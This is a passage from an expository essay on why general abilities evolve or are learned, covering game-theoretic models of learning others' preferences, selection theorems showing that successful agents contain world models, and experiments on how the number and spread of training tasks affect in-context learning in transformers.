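A naive player in this model learns each game separately, by finding out what paid off in it. In a new game she can use only her own payoffs. She might choose the restaurant with the higher average, which tonight is the first, at 3 against 2.5. This rule is sensible if she has no information about Ben, but it is wrong half the time when the payoffs are arranged like tonight's.

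A sophisticated player keeps track of Ben's choices between pairs of dishes. If she once saw him take liver over curry, she chooses the pizza restaurant tonight, even though she has never seen these four dishes together. Robalino and Robson call this ability a "theory of preferences". It is part of theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others.

The sophisticated player has far less to learn. Twenty dishes make 190 pairs but 160,000 (20⁴) games, because any of the 20 can fill each of the four places. A twenty-first dish adds 20 pairs and 34,481 games. Even without mirror images and games with repeated dishes, twenty dishes make 14,535 games.

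Robalino and Robson also give an example from vervet monkeys. When two groups fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the leopard alarm call, and all the monkeys scatter. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have given the call by accident during a losing fight and repeated it because it worked. Both kinds of monkey would give the call the next time their side was losing, but only the one that understood the fear would have a reason to try it in a quarrel over fruit.

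### The right amount of novelty

In the model, the set of possible outcomes grows by one at a time. When there are *N* outcomes, people play *N*^α games before the next one arrives, so a small α means fast novelty. For players with two options at each step, Robalino and Robson proved that the sophisticated type has a clear advantage when α is between 1 and 3. The reason is visible in the period after the twenty-first dish arrives:

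| α | Games before the next dish | New pairs to learn | New games to learn | Who can keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 20 | 34,481 | Neither type |
| 2 | 441 | 20 | 34,481 | Sophisticated players |
| 4 | 194,481 | 20 | 34,481 | Both types |

A new outcome adds roughly *N* pairs and 4*N*³ games, and the exponents of *N* give the limits of 1 and 3. These limits are exact only as the number of outcomes grows without bound. Between them, naive players eventually face almost only new games, while sophisticated players know almost all the preferences they need. The share of the population made up of sophisticated players who make the best use of this knowledge then approaches 100 percent, even if sophistication carries a small penalty in every game.

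When novelty arrives slowly, naive players have met most games before and may do as well as sophisticated players, so even a small disadvantage to being sophisticated can put the naive players ahead. When novelty arrives too fast, nobody knows Ben's tastes, and success depends on what each type does when it has to guess. The model differs from the simple claim that more variety favors more general abilities because it has both of these limits.

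The range widens in longer games. When three players move in turn, the first has to predict the other two. The limit for a naive player in that position rises from 3 to 7, but it stays at 1 for a sophisticated player.

The number of outcomes does not have to grow. Robalino and Robson describe a version in which each new outcome replaces an old one. The results are noisier, but within a range of replacement rates, naive players still usually face new games while sophisticated players can predict part of what they encounter.

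Earlier models gave intelligence less of an advantage. In a 1993 model by Dale Stahl, clever players often could not displace simple ones who happened to have the right strategy. A player with the right strategy has nothing to learn if the game never changes. In the newer model, that luck doesn't last, because Ann can't infer Ben's tastes from her own payoffs, and any fixed rule based on her payoffs alone is wrong in some share of new games.

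This result holds only if the competitors are restricted. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) acknowledge in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* that if the population contained a naive type for every possible list of responses, one of them would happen to have the right answer to every game that came up. That type would be unbeatable, and it would win outright if sophistication reduced fitness at all. They consider such a type implausible, understandably, since only 20 outcomes already produce 160,000 games and selection can only keep lists that some individual already has.

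A later theorem by the same three economists, which Robson and Robalino report, compares how many example games each type of player needs to reach a given accuracy. The number grows in proportion to *N*⁴ for naive players, *N*² for those who learn pairs, and *N* for those who also assume that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers curry to pizza and pizza to soup will prefer curry to soup. Doubling the number of dishes therefore multiplies the required examples by about 16, 4 and 2 respectively. Assuming transitivity is an inductive bias, and it speeds up learning only because Ben's preferences are in fact transitive.

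### What stays the same

The games in this model are new, but much else is fixed. Ann always moves before Ben, and his preferences never change. When a new dish appears, Ann knows immediately how much she likes it. So the model covers new combinations and new outcomes whose value to the player is already clear. Robalino and Robson call the novelty "circumscribed" and add that evolution could not deal with unrestricted novelty.

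They suggest that sophisticated players could also cope with occasional changes in preferences, but leave this out of the analysis. The counting argument gives this some support. Suppose Ben comes to prefer curry to liver. With 20 dishes, 1,596 games offer that pair at one restaurant or both, and Ann's prediction of his choice is now wrong in all of them. She can correct all of these predictions after seeing him choose curry over liver once. A naive player would have to relearn the affected games one at a time.

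Hidden motives would be harder to handle. In the model, large populations meet at random, so no single player gains by disguising a preference. In a small group that meets every week, Ben might order liver once to influence where Ann takes him later. If he starts choosing by price, or if they have to choose at the same time, the structure of the situation has changed, and Ann's record of his choices between pairs may mislead her.

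### What people did in the laboratory

Kimbrough and colleagues tested whether people learn each other's preferences in this way. In 20 sessions, 174 students at Simon Fraser University played 90 rounds of a game with the same structure as Ann and Ben's. Half of the students always chose first. Students saw their own payoffs but not the other player's, which were replaced by question marks. The payoffs came from seven fixed pairs of amounts, which made 105 different games. A student who chose first could therefore learn over time which results the others preferred.

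Pilot sessions showed that many players did fairly well by choosing the option with the higher average payoff. To make the task more revealing, the researchers gradually removed the easy games. From round 16, they left out games in which the student choosing first had an option that was better whatever the other player did. From round 31, they also left out games in which the option with the higher average payoff was the correct choice. The share of correct choices dropped at round 31 and then rose.

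Having played the same game before had no detectable effect on performance, but seeing others choose between the relevant pairs helped. Each additional observation of both pairs raised the odds of a correct choice by about 8 percent. Once the analysis accounted for these observations, the remaining improvement over time was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that people carry preferences from one game to another, but weaker evidence that they don't learn specific games, because few games came up often enough for such learning to show. The students who chose second took their higher payoff about 90 percent of the time, so their preferences were nearly as consistent as the theory assumes. The students already had their abilities when the experiment began, so we can't tell from it whether novelty selected for those abilities.

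The students also filled in two questionnaires on autism-related traits, which psychologists associate with difficulty in reading other people's intentions. Those who reported more such traits tended to learn preferences more slowly, with modest correlations of −0.28 and −0.22 after one student with an extreme learning rate was left out. Robson and Robalino report that the later published analysis found better evidence for learning from observed pairs than for inferring unobserved ones by transitivity, so people generalized, but perhaps less than they could have.

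### What a long list costs

A general capacity can beat even a complete list of specific responses if the list takes too many resources to acquire and use. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton modeled this possibility in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* while trying to explain why altruism and spite evolve.

In their main example, two players each choose an amount of effort, and each one's effort affects the other's payoff. With one choice of numbers, a player's payoff is

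own effort × (6 + half the partner's effort − own effort)

If both players maximize their own payoffs, each chooses an effort of 4 and earns 16. If each also gives the partner's payoff one-third as much weight as their own, both choose 4.5 and earn about 16.9. Earlier work found that this weight is stable under selection, provided players know each other's preferences and respond rationally to them. A selfish newcomer among these altruists earns only about 16.7, because partners who know he is selfish put in less effort with him.

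The stability is less secure if some players commit to a fixed effort. A player who always chooses 4.5 earns as much among the altruists as they do, so selection doesn't remove him. If working out the best response also reduces a player's payoff, he earns more than they do. But a population with a fixed effort of 4.5 isn't stable either, since a player who puts in a little less earns more. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, for a single game with such a penalty, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to play the selfish equilibrium as a fixed action, which in the example is an effort of 4.

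The outcome can reverse when players face many games. A player with fixed responses needs a separate number for each game, while a player who calculates can use the same weight on the partner's payoff in all of them. Suppose each stored response carries a penalty of 1 unit and the ability to calculate carries a total penalty of 15. The list then has the smaller penalty for ten games and the larger one for twenty. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations, when the penalty on game-specific parameters was large enough, populations converged on calculating players who gave some weight to their partners' payoffs. The mix of games affected how large the penalty had to be and how altruistic or spiteful the players became.

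The result across many games is numerical, and it assumes that players know each other's utility functions. The researchers defend this assumption by citing work on how people learn these functions through repeated interaction, but they acknowledge that players often have reason to send false signals.

In Robalino and Robson's model, a naive player fails because she has no suitable response to a new game. In the model discussed here, the player with a list has a response for every game and loses only because the list is too great a burden. Calculating therefore has an advantage only when there are many games, but none of them has to be unfamiliar. The calculating player can also respond to an unfamiliar game, but she does so with a weight that evolved for other games and may not suit the new one. For instance, if one player's effort harms the other enough, selection in that game alone would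 favor spite.

Robson made a related argument in 2002 by counting the entries an animal needs to choose among foods. An animal that assigns each food a utility needs 20 entries for 20 foods, while one that inherits a separate preference for each pair needs 190. Vromen replies that inherited behavior doesn't have to work pair by pair. He adds that comparing utilities takes effort every time, and that a full account would include the resources needed to encode the ability in the genes, grow the brain tissue and run it. His point about effort is strong, and Robson's count leaves that effort out. His point about pairs is weaker, because the obvious way to shorten the list is to rank the foods, and an animal that follows a fixed ranking already behaves as if it had a utility function.

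### Modules and rules of thumb

Vromen's main objection is that Robson compares too few designs. Robson considers an animal whose genes dictate each choice and one that chooses freely based on fixed utilities. Vromen proposes a third design, drawing on evolutionary psychology and the work of Gerd Gigerenzer's research group. This animal has many specialized mechanisms, or modules, that each respond only to certain inputs. Some of these modules may be simple rules of thumb, which Gigerenzer's group calls "fast and frugal heuristics".

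A collection of modules can be quite flexible. One may switch on when food is short and another when a rival appears, and each can contain instructions such as "if A, do X; if B, do Y". For recurring problems, this design saves time and avoids errors in deliberation. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that when two problems have different best solutions, two specialized procedures work better than one general one. As evidence for specialization, Vromen cites experiments in which people struggle to apply a simple rule of logic but do much better when the same task involves catching someone who cheats on a social agreement.

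The models partly support Vromen's view. When new situations arise slowly, Robalino and Robson's naive players can match the sophisticated ones, and beat them if sophistication carries a fitness penalty. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' single game, the fixed action wins. The laboratory results also fit a mixture of designs. Choosing the higher average is the kind of quick rule Vromen has in mind, and it served many players well in the pilot sessions. When it stopped working, the students improved by using what they had learned about other people's preferences.

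The disagreement is also narrower than it appears, because a sophisticated player might herself have a module. Her ability extends to any game in which she knows the other player's preferences over the outcomes, but she may be hopeless at finding water or avoiding snakes. Robalino and Robson say that it doesn't matter what the players think, or whether they think at all. A mechanism that only recorded what others choose and applied the record to new games would satisfy their theorem. The theorem supports a capacity that is general across games, which is much narrower than a capacity to solve any problem.

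Vromen also complains that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced anything like his bandit problems, or that the rigid competitors in the models ever existed. Robalino and Robson suggest that the move from forest to savannah exposed human ancestors to more novelty, but this doesn't show that the rate of novelty fell within the range their theorem requires. Vromen accepts that the benefits of a general problem-solver could outweigh its greater drawbacks under "massive novelty". But if the evolutionary psychologists are right, most of the problems that shaped human minds came up again and again, and such a problem-solver never evolved.

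## What must an agent contain if it succeeds at many different tasks?

The players in the last section's models had their abilities built in. Another approach is to suppose that an agent does well at a family of tasks and work out what information it must have to do so. If markets, evolution or training keep only the agents that succeed across the family, the remaining agents must have whatever that success requires. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls results of this kind *selection theorems*, and in 2021 he proposed a research program to find more of them.

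The usual candidate is a *world model*, meaning internal information sufficient to compute the consequences of actions. The recalculating baker's formula for demand is a simple world model, and it let her cope with the small grocery.

### A note for the harbor master

An early attempt at such a theorem concerned regulators, which are devices or agents that control a system, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that the proof shows only that the best regulator responds to each state of the system without unnecessary randomness, and a regulator that always does the same thing can meet that condition.

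They also measured success by how predictable the outcome is. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a city whose streets fill with garbage unless someone intervenes. A regulator that does nothing makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so it counts as a good one.

Wentworth's repaired version, the "gooder regulator" theorem, adds a delay and a choice of tasks. For example, a weather watcher studies the sky at dawn and leaves a short note for the harbor master, who at noon must decide from the note alone whether a particular boat should sail. If the only boat is a fishing boat that should sail when the chance of a storm is below 20 percent, the watcher only needs to write "sail" or "stay". If there is also a ferry with a limit of 5 percent and a lifeboat with a limit of 60 percent, the note must distinguish four ranges of probability. If boats can have any limit, the note must give the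 probability itself.

Wentworth proved that, in general, the stored information must be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each state of the system given what the regulator first observed. The shortest adequate note is the same for two mornings with the same posterior, because they call for the same decision about every boat. If the boats are varied enough, mornings with different posteriors call for different decisions about at least one boat, so their notes must differ.

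The theorem assumes that the regulator decides optimally, that its information arrives in stages, that storing information carries a penalty, and that the later information can pick out many different tasks. The tasks are varied enough if every difference between posteriors changes the best decision in at least one of them. A thousand more fishing boats with a limit of 20 percent would add nothing to the note, but one ferry would. A commenter suggested, and Wentworth broadly agreed, that real training may only partly meet the condition that tasks be varied. A neural network would then store the information that had mattered so far in its training.

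### Forced storms and tampered barometers

In the harbor master example, the questions vary but the weather always works the same way. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that keep doing well when the environment itself changes. It proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate *causal model*, which gives the effects of interfering with a system as well as the correlations within it.

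An agent that succeeds at many different tasks needs information about causes as well as correlations. Barometers fall before storms, so a forecaster can do well by predicting a storm whenever the reading is low. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the forecaster should ignore the reading. An agent that responds correctly both to a tampered barometer and to a change in the weather must have information about whether the barometer affects the weather or the weather affects the barometer.

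The proof recovers this information from the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a forecaster in a simulator must call each day "storm" or "calm", and storms normally occur on 30 percent of days. The operator then forces a storm on some share of days and announces the share. The best call switches to "storm" when the total chance of a storm passes 50 percent, which takes forced storms on about 29 percent of days. If storms normally occurred on only 10 percent of days, the switch would come at about 44 percent. An observer who sees only where the forecaster switches can therefore calculate how common storms normally are.

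Richens and Everitt do this for every variable that affects the agent's payoff, which gives them the probabilities and the causal links. Their result holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely balanced. When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it.

They also proved a converse that supports the breadth reply. Someone who has the causal model can work out good decisions for other objectives, and for a wider class of changes than the proof used to recover the model. Success under one set of changes therefore guarantees that the agent has the information it needs to handle many changes it has never encountered.

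However, the premises are demanding. The agent must know what has changed, as the forecaster knows the share of forced storms. Its decision must also not affect the environment. Forecasting meets this condition, but baking does not if today's price affects tomorrow's customers. A later theorem by Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan covers decisions that do affect the environment.

The changes must also involve variables that the environment already has. Richens and Everitt say that changes to the set of variables don't fit their framework naturally. If salt is a new variable on the hillside, the theorem doesn't apply. If salt was always a variable but its level was zero, the theorem applies only to plants that already cope with changes in salt.

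### The robot with two buttons

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The agent receives a goal such as "reach this state, then that one". The *depth* *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The environment has finitely many states, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Its failure rate is δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

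Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent reveal how the environment works. Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. An observer who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer does this by offering either-or goals. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 70 percent of attempts. The robot's goal is either to press the left button and then succeed on at most 60 of 100 attempts, or to press the right button and then succeed on more than 60. A competent robot presses right. If the threshold is 80, it presses left. By varying the threshold, the observer finds that the robot switches buttons near 70, and so learns the gripper's success rate without watching it pick up a cup. With *P* at 0.7 and a failure rate of 10 percent,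 the error in this estimate is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001.

This differs from the older theorems behind many as-if descriptions. Leonard Savage, for instance, showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximized expected utility under some set of beliefs, which may be entirely false. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds, not just that it is consistent.

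The proof needs only *n* of these goals to recover a given probability. Success at a fairly small set of simple tasks can therefore require an agent to have enough information, in principle, to achieve any goal in that environment.

But few agents could stay within one failure rate on every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal, with no randomness. It proves that no failure rate below 100 percent holds at every depth for such an agent unless the agent is optimal. Because small shortfalls compound, an agent that is 1 percent less likely than the best agent to complete each step has only 37 percent of the best agent's chance of completing 100 steps, and less than 1 percent of its chance of completing 500.

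Richens and colleagues' method worked in experiments even when this premise failed. They trained agents on records of random movement in environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

### Betting on averages

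*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent succeed at every goal with the requirement that it succeed on average. This is a better fit for selection over many environments, which also acts on average performance. The paper also allows agents to choose at random.

Nayebi treats the two buttons as a bet. For each combination of state, action and next state, and for each threshold *k* from 0 to *n*, the agent bets that the action will lead to that next state at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or more than *k* times. If one side of the bet has a chance of ½ + *m*, the other has a chance of ½ − *m*, so *m* measures how lopsided the bet is. Suppose the agent takes the worse side with probability *w*. Its regret, as a share of the best achievable chance, is then

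regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

In an 80–20 bet, *m* is 0.3. An agent that takes the worse side a tenth of the time wins 74 percent of the time instead of 80, for a regret of 7.5 percent. An agent with low regret must therefore choose well when a bet is lopsided. Low regret is little evidence that it chooses well in close bets, since an agent that always takes the worse side of a 51–49 bet has a regret of less than 4 percent.

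In deep goals, only a small share of the bets are close. The number of successes in *n* attempts typically varies by an amount proportional to √*n*, so bets are close only at thresholds within about that distance of the usual result. These make up a share of roughly 1/√*n* of all the thresholds. To estimate the probability, the observer adds up the agent's chances of betting on "more than *k*" at every threshold, subtracts ½ and divides by *n*. The close bets and the agent's mistakes on lopsided ones each contribute to the error, which gives Nayebi's bound:

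average error ≤ *t*/√*n* + average regret/*c* + a term of order 1/*n*

where *t* = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and *c* = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The number γ, between 0 and ½, is the value of *m* from which a bet counts as lopsided, and anyone applying the bound can choose it freely. With γ at 0.25, *t* is about 1.73 and *c* about 0.67. Leaving out the last term, the bound is then:

| Average regret | Depth 100 | Depth 10,000 |
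|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Greater depth reduces the error from close bets but does not remove the error from regret. Since *c* is always less than 1, the bound is never lower than the average regret.

This is a serious limitation, because most combinations of state, action and next state seldom or never occur, so the average can be low even if the agent knows nothing about the few transitions that do happen. In a world with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. Someone who guessed zero for every transition would have an average error of 0.05, which is lower than the 0.09 in the table. An agent that always bets on "at most *k*" needs no knowledge of this world, yet its average regret on deep goals is also about 0.05. In a world with 1,000 states, an agent's average regret would have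 to be below about 0.001 to show that it knows anything about that world.

### One-step goals

The bound is useless at a depth of 1, since *t* is more than 1 and no estimate of a probability can be wrong by more than 1. Richens and colleagues proved that a better method would not help if the agent pursues only goals it can achieve with its next action.

Suppose a robot only has to choose which hand to use to pick up a cup. The left hand is the better choice if it succeeds 90 percent of the time and the right hand 80 percent, or if the rates are 9 and 8 percent. Always using the left hand is optimal in both cases, so we can't tell from that habit how often either hand succeeds. In their proof, Richens and colleagues constructed a short-sighted agent that makes the best choices whatever the probability in question is.

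Nayebi points out that this is the loophole in Conant and Ashby's theorem, where constant behavior can be enough for immediate control. The button goals close the loophole by making the robot compare its success rate with a threshold. If the threshold is 50 successes in 100 attempts, a robot with a 90 percent success rate should press a different button from one with a 9 percent rate. For the breadth reply, this means thousands of one-step tasks may require less knowledge than a few tasks with many steps.

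### Agents that cannot see everything

Real agents rarely see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Richens and colleagues' theorem to agents that see only part of it. It also covers agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one-half. That limit rules out an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons, which can achieve half the best possible chance of success even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

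The extension to partial observation depends on how the goals are worded. Cifuentes's goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent may not need a model. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best behavior doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

Nayebi framed his goals for this setting as bets on future observations and derived what the agent must remember. Suppose two different histories lead to the same current observation but call for opposite bets, and the right bet is clearly better in each case. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must bet badly after at least one of them, so low regret on such pairs requires a memory that does.

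Bets at even odds still don't reveal the exact probabilities. An agent that gives a storm a 70 percent chance and one that gives it a 90 percent chance will both bet on the storm. If they can choose between that bet and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of winning, only the second agent will bet on the storm. Repeating the choice with many different lotteries reveals each agent's probability, much as boats with different limits did in the harbor.

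Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that are "never tested by the goals". For example, the two lines of plants with different moisture sensors behaved identically until the soil became salty, so both would pass every test in ordinary soil.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem for agents that must work out which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each when it reaches that place.

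One experiment tested this in a small maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent knows whether it should reach the upper or the lower end. The up and down controls are sometimes swapped, and the agent isn't told when. Guessing at the fork and sticking with the guess would succeed half the time. A network without memory succeeded only 19 percent of the time, because training pushed its choice at the fork in opposite directions. A network that received its last few moves as input reached 88 percent. Two recurrent networks, which carry information forward through the whole episode, reached 75 and 78 percent.

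Yamin and colleagues then tried to tell from the networks' internal activity whether the controls were swapped. They could not when an agent first arrived at the fork, because it had not yet used the controls that might be swapped. After an agent had tried one arm and come back, they were right 97 to 100 percent of the time for the networks with memory, but only half the time for the network without memory.

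### A table of correct answers

All these theorems assume that an agent succeeds and derive what information it must contain. The breadth reply depends on showing that a varied history leads to success in new situations, and the theorems do not show that broad training will produce an agent with low regret across the whole family of tasks. In ForkWorld, a recurrent network that received the state of the controls as an input still succeeded only 78 percent of the time, so a lack of that information can't explain its failures.

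The theorems also don't distinguish a general ability from a list of answers. Suppose the gripper robot carries a printed table with instructions to press the right button for thresholds from 0 to 69 and the left button from 70 to 100. An observer can infer a success rate of about 70 percent from the table, so the robot contains a world model in the theorem's sense. If the robot then has to choose between picking up three cups in a row and another job with a 40 percent chance of success, the other job is better, because the chance of picking up all three cups is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. But the table has no entry for this choice, and the robot can't calculate the answer.

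Richens and colleagues acknowledge proving only that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They suggest that learning such models during training could explain how general abilities emerge. Their suggestion is more plausible when the family of tasks is large. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store an answer to each. But the answers to the few goals that the proof requires would fit easily in a table. An agent that succeeds at a small family of tasks must therefore contain the information in a world model, but it may not have had to learn how to use that information.

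An agent's knowledge can also be patchy. Lu and colleagues devised a test that checks an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, and applied it in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that passed the test, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that failed, it often got stuck in loops. The test requires each transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it can show where an agent is competent in a known environment but can't predict how the agent will do in an unknown one.

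Lu and colleagues also proved that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behavior would count as doing well. A forecaster who can choose the agent's beliefs after seeing its behavior can therefore describe even a failing agent as an optimizer. A prediction that an agent will act as if it were optimizing is informative only if the forecaster specifies both the agent's beliefs and its objective beforehand.

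Even an accurate model that the agent uses well may not carry over to another environment. If the robot's gripper wears out and its success rate falls from 70 to 40 percent, the robot will keep choosing as if the rate were still 70 percent until it learns otherwise. Richens and colleagues add that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in a familiar one. If the barometer and the weather always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which affects the other, but it needs that knowledge once someone tampers with the barometer.

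Finally, a world model does not include an objective. In the button experiment, the observer gives the robot its goal and must know that goal to interpret the robot's choice. Two robots could have the same accurate model of a kitchen, and one might use it to put the cups away while the other breaks them. To predict what either robot will do in a new kitchen, a forecaster also has to know its goal. The robot's record in familiar kitchens may not be enough to distinguish that goal from a *proxy*, a feature that merely accompanied success there.

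## Does the number of training tasks matter, or how far apart they are?

The theorems in the last section apply to agents that already succeed at a family of tasks. Learning theorists ask instead how many tasks a learner must practice before we can expect it to do well on others. Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) gave an early general answer.

### What a sample of tasks guarantees

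In Baxter's model, the learner has to find a good inductive bias, which is a set of candidate rules. The set must be small enough that a few examples are enough to pick out the right rule, but it must contain a good rule for every task. In handwriting recognition, for instance, telling each letter from the others is a separate task. Rules that ignore small rotations suit all of these tasks, so a learner that considers only such rules needs fewer examples of each new letter.

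The learner draws *n* tasks at random from a distribution *Q*, sees *m* examples of each, and chooses the set whose best rules make the fewest errors on them. Baxter proved that if *n* and *m* are large enough, the chosen set will very probably suit new tasks from *Q* almost as well as it suited the training tasks. Practicing many tasks also reduces the work for each one. Leaving out constant factors, a network that learns features shared by all the tasks needs about

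*a* + *b*/*n*

examples per task. Here *a* is the number it would need if it already had the right features, and *b* measures how complex the possible features are. With *a* at 20 and *b* at 1,000, a single task takes 1,020 examples, while 100 tasks take 30 each. In an experiment that Baxter reports, a learner worked out a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others.

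The guarantee depends on random sampling, as an opinion poll does. Polling more French voters makes the poll more accurate about French voters but not about Brazilians. The number of tasks Baxter's formula requires depends on the desired accuracy and confidence and on the variety of biases available to the learner, but not on how much the tasks differ. A learner can meet that requirement by sampling enough nearly identical tasks, and the guarantee then covers only new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

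Even for new draws, the guarantee covers only the average error. If the average error on new tasks is at most 0.05, at most one task in ten can have an error of 0.5 or higher, but that tenth may include the tasks that matter most. For an accuracy of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, the formula gives at least 130,000 tasks. That many are enough, but the example of the Japanese characters suggests that a learner can manage with far fewer.

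### Learning a judge's tastes from examples

Experiments can test learners on tasks from outside *Q*, which the theorem does not cover. Many of these experiments use in-context regression, a method that *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) helped establish.

As an illustration, imagine a judge at a baking contest. Each cake contains a little more or less of every ingredient than the standard recipe, and the judge's score, measured from the score for the standard cake, is

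score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

where *x*₁ is the extra sugar, *x*₂ the extra butter and so on, and the weights *w* are the judge's tastes. A baker who has seen enough scored cakes can work out the tastes and predict the next score.

In-context regression gives a transformer the same problem. The transformer's input lists several cakes with their scores, then one unscored cake, and it must predict the missing score. All the scores in a list come from one judge. This is meta-learning again, but each task is a judge instead of a coin. The transformer's own weights stay fixed after training, so it can adapt to a new judge only by using the examples in its input.

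In terms of this example, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training judges. Each cake had eight ingredients, each list had up to 16 cakes, and the scores included some random error. The researchers drew the judges' tastes from a normal distribution and compared each network with two ideal predictors. The first, which is Bayes-optimal for the training tasks, has a record of every training judge's tastes and assumes that each new list was scored by one of those judges. The second allows for any tastes from the normal distribution. It uses ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls its estimates slightly toward zero.

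With about 64 training judges or fewer, the networks behaved like the first predictor and did badly with new judges. With many more, they came close to ridge regression. The change happened between about 16,000 and 33,000 judges. Up to the lower number, extra training on the same judges made the networks less like ridge regression, and beyond the higher number it made them more like it.

These numbers are small for such a large space of tastes. Doubling the number of ingredients from 8 to 16 and then to 32 roughly doubled the threshold each time, although the number of judges needed to cover the possible tastes grows exponentially.

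Later theory reproduces the effect. In the simplified model of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), further training raises the error on new tasks when there are few training tasks and lowers it when there are many. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), the switch also occurs when the training tasks have a structure of their own, and the point at which it occurs does not depend on the test tasks.

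However, the general method may not last. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyzes networks that learn from documents on a limited number of topics. With enough topics, a general solution appears first, but further training replaces it with one specialized in those topics. The more topics there are, the longer the general solution lasts. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold, even when they trained small networks four times as long.

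### Spreading the tasks out

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead varied how far apart the training tasks were, and tested the networks on tasks from outside the training range.

They gave all the judges tastes of the same strength, so the judges differ only in direction, like points on the surface of a sphere. The angle between two judges measures how much they disagree. At 0 degrees they give the same scores, at 90 degrees one judge's scores don't help predict the other's, and at 180 degrees their scores are exactly opposite.

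The main experiment had ten ingredients and 50 cakes per list. Each network's training judges came from a spherical cap, so their tastes all lay within a certain angle of one reference judge's. Goddard and colleagues trained 12 networks, with caps from 15 degrees to the full 180. They drew a new judge for every list, so each network trained on more than seven million judges, and only the spread of those judges differed between networks.

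Networks with caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well with new judges from inside the cap and worse with those outside it. Networks with wider caps did about equally well with every judge, including those almost opposite the reference judge. When the scores contained random errors, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

An angle of 120 degrees is two-thirds of the way to 180, but a 120-degree cap covers far more than two-thirds of the possible tastes. With ten ingredients, two judges chosen at random usually agree about some and disagree about others. Most judges are therefore somewhere near 90 degrees from the reference judge, and very few are near 0 or 180. The exact share of the sphere within an angle φ is

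∫₀^φ sin⁸θ dθ / ∫₀^180° sin⁸θ dθ

where the exponent is the number of ingredients minus two. This gives the following shares:

| Half-angle of the cap | Share of tastes covered, ten ingredients | Share covered, three ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 15% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 105° | 78% | 63% |
| 120° | 94% | 75% |
| 135° | 99.3% | 85% |

The networks that coped with every judge had thus trained on all but the most extreme 6 percent of tastes, or all but 1 percent when the scores were noisy, so the result is less dramatic than the angle suggests. But coverage can't fully explain it, because Goddard and colleagues also found the switch near 120 degrees with only three ingredients, where a quarter of the tastes lie outside the cap.

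To see how spread and number interact, the researchers trained another 480 networks, four for each combination of 12 caps and 10 numbers of judges, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained with few judges did badly with new judges both inside and outside the cap. Networks trained with many judges from a narrow cap did well only inside it, while those trained with many judges from a wide cap did well everywhere. When there were few judges, a wide cap could hurt performance inside the cap, perhaps because the judges were further apart.

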